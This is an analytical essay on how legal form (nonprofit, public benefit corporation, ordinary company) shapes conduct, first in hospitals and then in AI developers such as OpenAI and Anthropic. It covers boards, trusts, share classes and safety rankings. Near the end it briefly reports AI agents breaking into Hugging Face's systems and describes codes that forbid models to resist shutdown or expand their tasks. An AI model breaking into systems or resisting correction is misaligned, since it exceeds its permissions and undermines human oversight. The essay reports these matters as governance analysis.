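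Comparing hospitals in the same town can also overstate the effect of legal form. Horwitz and Nichols cite research by Clement and colleagues in which for-profit hospitals gave less charity care where nonprofits gave more. If a for-profit turns away uninsured patients because a nonprofit nearby accepts them, the two look very different, but the for-profit might have treated some of those patients if it were the only hospital in town. The gap then partly reflects how the hospitals divided the patients. Measuring the effect of form on a whole town requires comparing towns with different mixes of owners, which is harder because the reasons the mixes differ may also affect care.

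### Raising money without shares

Competition affects a nonprofit's income, and a new building or laboratory may cost many times what the nonprofit earns in a year. Suppose a hospital with a yearly surplus of $20 million needs $200 million for a new wing. If it borrows the money at 5 percent over 20 years, it must pay about $16 million a year. If its surplus then fell by $5 million, it could not cover the payment, so managers have a strong reason to close units that lose money. A for-profit could sell shares instead and skip its dividend in a bad year. A nonprofit that earns only $5 million a year probably could not borrow the $200 million.

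Nonprofits have some compensating advantages. Horwitz notes that they can receive tax-deductible gifts and issue more kinds of tax-exempt bonds than for-profits can. A hospital with a $100 million endowment that earns 7 percent gains $3 million a year if it borrows $100 million at 4 percent instead of spending the endowment. Research she cites found that nonprofit hospitals paid less for capital than for-profits in the 1970s and more in the early 1980s, so neither form has a permanent advantage in the cost of capital.

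Horwitz concluded that differences in hospitals' goals explain their choice of services better than differences in the cost of capital do. Capital seems unlikely to explain the gap in psychiatric emergency care, which needs staff more than expensive machines. Duggan's finding on financial constraints also suggests that rivals matter more to hospitals than access to money. However, the cuts that nonprofit hospitals made after their investment losses in 2008 show that a shortage of money can still change what they offer.

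According to Horwitz, some hospitals that converted to for-profit status said they did so because they needed capital. This explanation is partly one of convenience, since managers would rather cite a need for capital than poor results. But the need can be real in industries that must spend heavily before they earn anything and where lenders could recover little if the plan failed. OpenAI, for instance, added for-profit subsidiaries because donations could not pay for its research.

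Legal scholars have proposed ways to raise such money without giving control of the organization to people who want only profit. One is a low-interest bond that converts into shares if the founders abandon the social mission, which gives existing owners a reason to keep it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes this and similar bonds but notes that few investors want them. A company that needs billions therefore has to attract investors who expect an ordinary return.

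### Amoral drift

Once a company has sold shares, its social aims face a further threat, which Hart and Zingales (2017) call amoral drift in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. Suppose a listed company can make a profit of 100 cleanly, or 150 by a method that does 60 of damage to outsiders. If its shareholders count more than 50 of the 60 as a loss of their own, they will vote for the clean method, and the company will be worth 100.

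A bidder who cares only about money offers 120 for all the shares and says that anyone who refuses will receive a price based on 110 after the takeover. A small shareholder knows that her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for it. If the bid succeeds, she is better off having sold at 120 than at 110. If it fails, she can buy her shares back at the old price. She sells, the others reason the same way, and the bidder switches to the dirty method and gains 30, even though most of the shareholders would have voted against the switch.

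Nobody has a matching incentive to clean up a dirty company. A buyer would have to pay 150 for a company that would earn 100 once cleaned up, and each well-meaning investor would rather someone else took that loss. Takeover pressure therefore favors the dirty method, and a board that fears a bid may choose that method to keep the share price up, even if no bid comes.

Legal safeguards against this are weak. Founders can write a mission into the company's charter, but courts seldom second-guess directors' business decisions, and a broad mission is harder to enforce than a duty to make money. For this reason, Hart and Zingales doubted that benefit corporations would work well. Founders can also make directors hard to remove, but that protects incompetent directors too. Hart and Zingales preferred to let shareholders vote on major policies, which protects the mission only if most shareholders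 support it.

Hart and Zingales considered this kind of takeover a thing of the past in the United States, because American law has made it difficult to pay holdouts much less than other shareholders, and companies can adopt defenses that in effect force a bidder to win a vote first. They thought a weaker drift remained, caused by directors and fund managers who wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximize the share price. The argument assumes that people feel responsible only for decisions they could have changed. If shareholders in general refused on principle to sell to a polluter, the bid would fail.

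Tougher competition can also make shareholders less willing to use the dirty method. Suppose a company sells 10 units at a price of 10, and each unit costs 6 to make by the dirty method and 8 by the clean one. Choosing the clean method lowers profit from 40 to 20. If rivals push the price down to 7, the dirty method earns only 10 and the clean one loses money, so the company can avoid polluting only by closing and giving up the 10. Shareholders who value the avoided damage at 15 would vote for the dirty method when the price is 10 and for closing when it is 7. But managers and workers who want the company to survive may disagree, and closing may prevent little damage if a dirtier rival takes over the customers.

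Events since 2017 also complicate the theory. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, describe a dramatic rise in shareholder activism on environmental and social questions, including cases where shareholders press for actions that may lower a company's market value. Shareholders therefore do not always push companies toward profit. The 2017 paper presents a model and does not measure how often companies abandon their aims, so it does not show which tendency is stronger.

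The Harvard Law Review chapter accepts that companies drift but disputes who causes the drift. In a young private company, a few skilled employees and a large supplier may hold very valuable shares. They want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving or withdrawing what they supply. Rules that keep outside shareholders from controlling the board do not remove that threat.

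## How AI companies are set up and who can decide

Hart and Zingales worried that a bidder who cares only about money could buy control of a company with a social aim. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to guard against this by letting bodies with a duty to the public choose directors. The other large American developers are ordinary for-profit companies or belong to one. The table shows how the companies were set up in December 2026.

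| Developer | Legal form | Right to profits | Control rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Shareholders, including the Foundation with 26 percent | The Foundation appoints all directors, and its safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed on the stock market since November 2026 | Shareholders | A trust elects most directors, and the founders' votes decide the rest |
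| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed for-profit company | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's two founders hold about half the votes |
| Meta | Listed for-profit company | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| Microsoft | Listed for-profit company | Shareholders | Shareholders, with one vote per share and no controlling owner |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit company | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk holds most of the votes |

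Even among the ordinary companies, legal form is a poor guide to who decides. Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders together, so they could not stop him from giving up profit for safety or the reverse. Microsoft's shareholders, by contrast, can replace its directors. DeepMind was an independent British company until Google bought it in 2014, and its founders later spent years negotiating for more legal independence without getting it.

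### What PBC law asks of directors

Musk started xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. The company gave up the status in 2024 and became part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls, in February 2026. The law makes giving up the status fairly easy. In Delaware, a simple majority of the voting shares has been enough since 2020 to turn a PBC into an ordinary corporation, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

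While a company remains a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors must balance profit against the public interest, but the law does not specify how much weight to give each. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. Suppose a PBC would earn $5 billion by releasing a new AI model now, or $4 billion by releasing it after six more months of safety testing. Its directors could probably defend either choice in court.

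Directors of an ordinary corporation could probably defend the delay too, by arguing that an accident would cost shareholders more in the long run. In the 2026 law article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss therefore thinks the legal protection PBC status gives careful directors is largely unnecessary. Startup investors also rarely sue over such decisions.

The right to sue does little for the public. At Anthropic's initial price of $83 a share, a shareholder needed about 24,000 shares to reach the $2 million threshold for a suit. Many investment funds own that much, but a fund has little reason to sue a company for neglecting the public to earn more.

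There is little research on existing PBCs. The legal scholar Haskell Murray reported in 2015 that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he examined had published the report their state required. In 2021, Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that ordinary venture capital funds had invested in PBCs, not only funds with a social purpose. The ordinary funds would probably not have invested if they had expected the form to cost them much. Neither study compared how PBCs and ordinary companies treat outsiders. Any such comparison would be subject to selection bias, because founders who choose the form probably care more about its purpose to begin with.

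Delaware requires only a statement to shareholders every two years. Anthropic plans to publish a report every year, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes a closing commentary by the trust that elects most of its directors, though the report is still mainly the company's assessment of itself.

### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors did not elect any of the board's members.

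#### The removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do so. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and was OpenAI's largest investor and its computing supplier. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

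Employees and investors had no votes on the nonprofit's board, yet they reversed its decision within a week, which can make the nonprofit's control look worthless. Many of the staff held valuable stakes in the company, so their pressure on the board is an example of the threat that the Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift describes.

The directors still won some concessions through their formal power. In the settlement, Altman and his ally Greg Brockman initially lost their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. The episode is a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous product, because the investigation found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the firing. A board that gave staff a clear reason for its decision, such as a failed safety test, might have kept more of their support.

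#### What the attorneys general won

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand control of its business to a new public benefit corporation (PBC) and leave the nonprofit to make grants for health care, education and science. A nonprofit is not free to do this, because it must use its assets for its charitable purpose. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have gone to court to block the plan. In April 2025 a group of AI researchers, lawyers and economists, including three Nobel laureates, asked them to do so in an open letter called *Not for Private Gain*.

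The attorneys general negotiated instead. OpenAI completed a different restructuring on October 28, 2025, after agreeing to 20 conditions. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the aims as keeping charitable assets for their intended use, giving priority to safety and keeping the company in California. The campaign behind the letter compared the outcome with the old structure and the first proposal in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025):

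| | Before (2019–2025) | OpenAI's proposal (December 2024) | Outcome (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the for-profit business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and has approval rights over safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
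| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds two kinds of stock. Its 26 percent of the common stock gives it a share of the profits, and a separate Class N share gives it power over the board. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell all of its common stock and still choose the directors. Bracy, who belongs to a coalition critical of the restructuring, argues that OpenAI should explain this to investors more fully.

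Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, but both it and the other shareholders can remove them. The other shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. If each common share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to favor it. Even if the vote succeeded, the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

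The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair must not sit on the PBC's board. But ordinary releases don't need the committee's approval. An internal group advises on each model's risks, and the chief executive or a deputy decides whether the model is safe enough, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in. Not For Private Gain warns that the committee will need ample resources to do this, and that OpenAI has defined some of the committee's powers only in an unpublished document.

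If the Foundation's directors fail to use these powers, the attorneys general can hold them to their duties. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet with the two offices at least every three months. The company must also give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights, and pay for experts to help the attorneys general assess it.

#### Two boards with mostly the same members

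At the time of the restructuring, all of the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the PBC's board. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. He is also a nonvoting observer on the PBC's board.

The overlap between the two boards matters because the Foundation's main power is to choose and dismiss the PBC's directors, and most of the people judging a director's performance would be that director and close colleagues. They owe loyalty to the mission when acting for the Foundation, but must also consider shareholders when acting for the PBC, except on safety and security. The attorneys general require yearly training in these duties, which may help honest directors keep them separate but can't give them an independent view of their own work.

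Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation's finances could also bias the safety committee toward speed. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the value of the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, from about $500 billion to about $5 trillion. If the company were just short of that target in the fourteenth year, holding back a profitable model could cost the Foundation a great deal of money for its charitable work.

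A stock-market listing would add shareholders who want growth. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Days later, news broke that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its advertising, use of data and treatment of minors, among other things. If OpenAI's structure lowers the price investors offer, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask to loosen the October 2025 agreement.

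### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a PBC. Anthropic later said this was insufficient because PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to care. So in 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

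The trustees hold a single special share that elects four of the company's seven directors. They do not run the company or set its strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they thought a model was too dangerous, they could advise against its release or replace directors, but they could not forbid the release themselves. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit rule that such decisions must go to the board.

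Vacancies can weaken this power. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The other three directors were Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei, who is his sister, and an investors' representative. The chief executive could generally break a tie, so the trust's nominees would generally have lost a vote if the other three directors all opposed them.

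#### Shares with votes and shares with profits

Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026. It raised $81 billion in the sale, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, gives the figures). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

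| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
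| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's nonvoting Class N stock has nothing to do with OpenAI's Class N share, which controls a board.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. At the initial price, the seven together held roughly 9 percent of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80 percent of that. They could end up with about 2 percent of the profits and still win every general vote, including the elections of the three directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

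If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder. The trust's share has no expiry date.

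#### How the trust can lose its powers

Under the trust's original design, a supermajority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required majority would grow over time. The trustees could also agree on amendments with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors.

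This last route protects shareholders if the trustees behave foolishly. It also means the trust keeps its powers only while enough shareholders tolerate how it uses them. A trust that did what its designers intended and blocked several profitable models would be most at risk of losing its powers.

Who can overrule the trust is less clear now that the founders control most general votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees do so together. If so, outside investors could not dismantle the trust alone, but the people it is supposed to supervise could. KSL adds that if the trust's stock passed to someone else, directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. Without the trust, that duty would be little more than the ordinary duty of a PBC's directors.

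Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees. This may have helped preserve the mission, but it makes their independence from the founders harder to judge.

### Power without votes

Weiss doubts that structures like these can do what their founders hope. People who supply a company's money, computing power or expertise can pressure its directors without having a vote. Even directors who care only about the public may give in if refusing would mean that the company fails and less careful rivals take its place.

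Anthropic's contracts show how investors and lenders could influence a company's decisions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's shares carry no votes, but that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. If the directors wanted to delay a model for six months, they might have to weigh a missed target and lost funding as well as lost sales. The chip maker Broadcom holds notes that help Anthropic pay for chips. Anthropic adds the 9 percent interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so if it drew the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. A company with that much debt would have less room to give up revenue for its mission, like a nursing home that a private equity fund has bought with debt. Neither contract shows that Google or Broadcom has ever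 influenced a safety decision.

Weiss also argues that outside directors may know too little. A founder who works with the models every day may spot a danger that a former official or hospital executive would miss. Independence protects against directors who ignore a danger for money, but it doesn't help directors recognize one.

Weiss is also doubtful about limits on profit. For example, a technology company could invest $1 billion in an AI developer under a cap that holds its profit to $500 million, and the developer could then spend $10 billion on the investor's data centers. If a fifth of that is profit, the investor earns $2 billion that the cap does not cover. Caps may also discourage precautions, because an owner with a capped return has less to gain from spending now on safety that would make the company more valuable in ten years.

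Unusual structures could also scare off investors and staff. Anthropic's share sale is evidence against this, since buyers paid more than the expected price range of $70 to $78 for stock that cannot outvote the founders. But Weiss is writing about AI startups in general, and Anthropic was one of the most sought-after companies in the world. A startup with no revenue might not be able to sell shares on similar terms.

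### Why enforceable powers still matter

Weiss's strongest example is OpenAI in 2023, when staff and investors overcame the board. The events of 2024 and 2025 are evidence against Weiss's argument. OpenAI's management and investors had the money, staff and computing power, and they wanted a PBC free of the nonprofit's control. They did not get it, because two attorneys general had a legal claim over the nonprofit's assets. xAI could drop its benefit status without facing such a claim.

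This protection has limits, since the public still lost some things in the restructuring, such as the nonprofit's authority over AGI and its right to profits above the caps. The attorneys general negotiated when they might have sued, and state offices that lack the resources to watch ordinary charities may struggle to supervise a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the agreement's 20 conditions give them specific promises to check. Under OpenAI's first proposal, only shareholders could have sued if the PBC abandoned its mission.

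Anthropic has no comparable agreement with a public official. According to a legal paper described in Fortune, its structure is nonetheless the better of the two, though a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The trust's designers explained in 2023 that the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. If the trustees stopped using their powers, the company and these shareholders would therefore have the clearest right to complain, but they would also stand to earn more from the trustees' inaction.

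## Whether the conduct of AI companies follows their legal form

Two large AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are mission-bound, meaning that a body with a duty to the public chooses most or all of their directors. Their main rivals are ordinary companies. If legal form matters, these two should differ visibly from the rest, for example in how they test their models, what they publish and whether they keep promises that become expensive. Several groups have compared AI companies on such measures, but their methods are much weaker than those of the best studies of hospitals or thrifts.

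### Safety scores by legal form

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and the overall score is the average of the six. The table includes three of the areas. Safety frameworks are the documents in which a company explains how it will handle catastrophic risks.

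| Company | Legal form | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | B− | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a for-profit company | 2.01 | C | C− | B− |
| Meta | For-profit company | 1.32 | C− | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | For-profit company | 0.88 | D− | F | D |
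| Alibaba Cloud (China) | For-profit company | 0.87 | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | Part of a for-profit company | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | For-profit company | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral (France) | For-profit company | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

The two mission-bound companies ranked first and second, averaging 2.47 points against 0.93 for the other seven. But Google DeepMind scored only 0.27 points below OpenAI, while the best and worst of those seven were 1.68 points apart. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, though neither had changed its legal form.

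The result is partly circular, because one of the 37 things the experts considered was whether a company's structure lets it put safety before profit. For the December edition, the Future of Life Institute gave them a sheet describing Anthropic's structure as "finetuned for the ability to handle extreme events with humanity's interests in mind". The July edition dropped that phrase. But legal form probably had little direct effect on the ranking, because the order stays the same without the governance grades. The other letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta.

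Disclosure may have mattered more. The experts could credit only what they could see, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire and took the last four places. The experts also knew which company they were grading, and each decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored only the safety frameworks of 12 companies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and Cohere, an ordinary Canadian corporation, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, 20 points more than Anthropic.

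These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break. The two rankings are not independent, because the Future of Life Institute used criteria and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the second study.

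The mission-bound companies stood out more for openness than for testing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies for employees who report wrongdoing. Only Anthropic had published both the standing instructions its chatbot receives and a description of how its models should behave. OpenAI had published only the description, and xAI had published some of the instructions. For risk assessment, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes it easier for people to do harm.

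### How little nine companies can prove

Two mission-bound companies could occupy 21 different pairs of places in a ranking of seven (7 × 6 ÷ 2). If legal form had no effect, they would take the top two places by chance 1 time in 21, a probability of 0.048, which is just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The probability that the two mission-bound companies would take the top two places by chance depends on which companies are compared. The nine companies in the index form 36 possible pairs, so the probability is 1 in 36 (0.028). The five companies with American owners may be a fairer comparison, because Chinese and European companies operate under different laws, and among those five the probability is 1 in 10. The result is also sensitive to small changes in scores. If Google DeepMind had scored 0.3 points more, OpenAI would have come third, and the probability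 that both mission-bound companies would place in the top three of nine by chance is 1 in 12.

Other traits fit the ranking about as well. Five of the nine companies have American owners, and four of those five took the top four places. A random ranking would produce that about 1 time in 25. Interviewed for *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, wondered whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have worked on this longest, but he declined to speculate.

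The two mission-bound companies are not independent cases either, because Anthropic's founders brought many of their ideas about AI risk from OpenAI. DeepMind's founders had also wanted more autonomy from Google, so the top three companies may resemble each other more in their founders' outlook than in their legal form. But founders' outlook does not reliably predict conduct either. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and has long warned about AI, yet his company xAI ranked seventh.

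Researchers studying hospitals dealt with such problems by following ones that changed owner. Only two AI developers in the index have made a comparable change. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, six months before the first edition of the index, so there are no scores from before the change. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but its closest rivals were rewriting their safety policies during the same period, and no similar company kept OpenAI's old form to serve as a control.

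### Promises that became expensive

It is easiest to judge whether a company follows its mission when keeping a promise costs money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some kind of pledge to pause if their models became too dangerous for the available safeguards. By mid-2026, all four had weakened or abandoned their pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, told Krishan that Anthropic had promised to pause on its own but now promises only to consider pausing if its competitors do the same. She said OpenAI attached similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges altogether. The mission-bound companies therefore kept a little more of their promise than the ordinary ones did, though a conditional promise to consider pausing commits them to little.

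Dropping a pledge to pause even if rivals don't does not prove that a company puts profit first. Suppose a six-month pause means 60 in delayed benefits and lost income. It prevents harm worth 100 if all the leading companies pause, but only 20 if one does, because its rivals release similar models anyway. A company that cared only about the public would then pause only if the others did. One that cared only about profit might offer the same terms, because a joint pause would not put it behind its rivals, so readers cannot tell from the pledge's wording which kind of company wrote it. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made its original promise, so the change still counts against the reliability of its commitments.

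The record on military work is similar. Between 2024 and 2026, all four companies reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI. But in February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because it would not allow them to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. This is the clearest known case of a mission-bound AI company giving up money to keep a stated limit.

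The limit was narrow. News reports linked Anthropic's AI to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even its use in such a strike would not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's work, at the same level as its employees have. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, and that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support. If the mission-bound companies admit evaluators on these terms and the others do not, that will be better evidence that legal form affects conduct than any of the scores.

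### The argument that every structure ends in the same place

*Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report by the legal scholar Lévesque (2026) for the AI Now Institute, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all say they want to benefit humanity. It concludes that the three organize themselves differently but "ultimately converge towards for-profit goals", and that they resolve any conflict between mission and money in favor of money. Lévesque attributes this to the cost of AI, which forces all three to keep raising funds. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

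In an advance summary in *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) predicts that going public will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first. Lévesque also sees an advantage for critics, because listed companies must disclose more and activists can buy their shares.

Lévesque argues convincingly that structure alone does not force a company to follow its mission. The stronger claim, that financial interests always override the mission, fits poorly with Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Similar conduct across the three companies does not prove that legal form has no effect. The two mission-bound companies may have raised standards at Google DeepMind, much as nonprofit nursing homes seem to improve their for-profit neighbors. If so, Google DeepMind would have behaved worse without them.

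#### A year after OpenAI's agreement

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring published the *OpenAI Report Card* in the fall of 2026, a year after the company's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, because the Foundation and the company still have nearly the same directors.

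They also accused it of neglecting safety. OpenAI had removed the explicit reference to safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams. It closed the last of these, the Preparedness team, shortly before its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, the new structure cannot have caused all the closures, because they took place over about two years and OpenAI closed at least one team before the nonprofit lost some of its control in 2025.

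A third complaint is that OpenAI's insiders have conflicts of interest. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Some converted colleges had similar ties to their former owners. Such ties give insiders a reason to overpay a supplier, but they do not prove that OpenAI has done so.

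OpenAI says that, under the restructuring, the new company must advance its mission and consider everyone it affects, so that the mission and commercial success support each other. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents and asked California's governor for stricter rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. Critics reply that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary.

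The report card measures OpenAI against its own promises, not against other companies. Meta and Microsoft have no agreement with an attorney general about their mission, so nobody could write a similar report card for them. OpenAI can be judged this way only because its nonprofit origins gave it obligations that ordinary companies do not have.

### Ordinary companies with rules, mission-bound companies in dispute

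In September 2026 Microsoft, an ordinary company, published a draft code of conduct that forbids its AI models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their task without permission, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Anthropic already had a rule against resisting shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call that rule the right one for the machine, but point out that it does not settle who may switch the machine off. Publishing a draft costs far less than delaying a product, so the code is only weak evidence that Microsoft would behave like a mission-bound company under pressure.

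Some commitments now apply to companies of both kinds. On September 29, executives signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Reuters (2026) reports that six companies agreed to carry out its safety measures: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) calls the accord only "morally binding". The accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since told the companies to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

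If all six companies comply with the accord, legal form will predict less of their visible conduct. But because the accord carries no penalties, it may also become a useful test of whether legal form matters. All six made the same promises at the same time, and outsiders will be able to see whether the two mission-bound companies keep them longer than the other four.

#### Staff who object

Mission-bound companies have had public disputes over safety. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 with warnings about the risks. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not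 yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human aims.

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

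These disputes do not clearly show that the mission has failed. On Hwang and Lund's theory, a sincere purpose attracts people who object when the organization strays, so a company with a mission should have more open conflict than one without. Ordinary companies have disputes too. An engineer has brought a claim that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google denies. Meta obtained an order that exposes a former director to a $50,000 fine each time she breaks an agreement not to disparage the company.

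Outsiders can learn more from how a company treats people who object than from how many object. The two mission-bound companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, differ in this respect. In 2024 Anthropic publicly gave up using severance agreements to stop former employees from criticizing it. OpenAI's use of such agreements, some of which put former employees' shares at risk, caused a public dispute the same year.

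#### AI agents that broke into other companies

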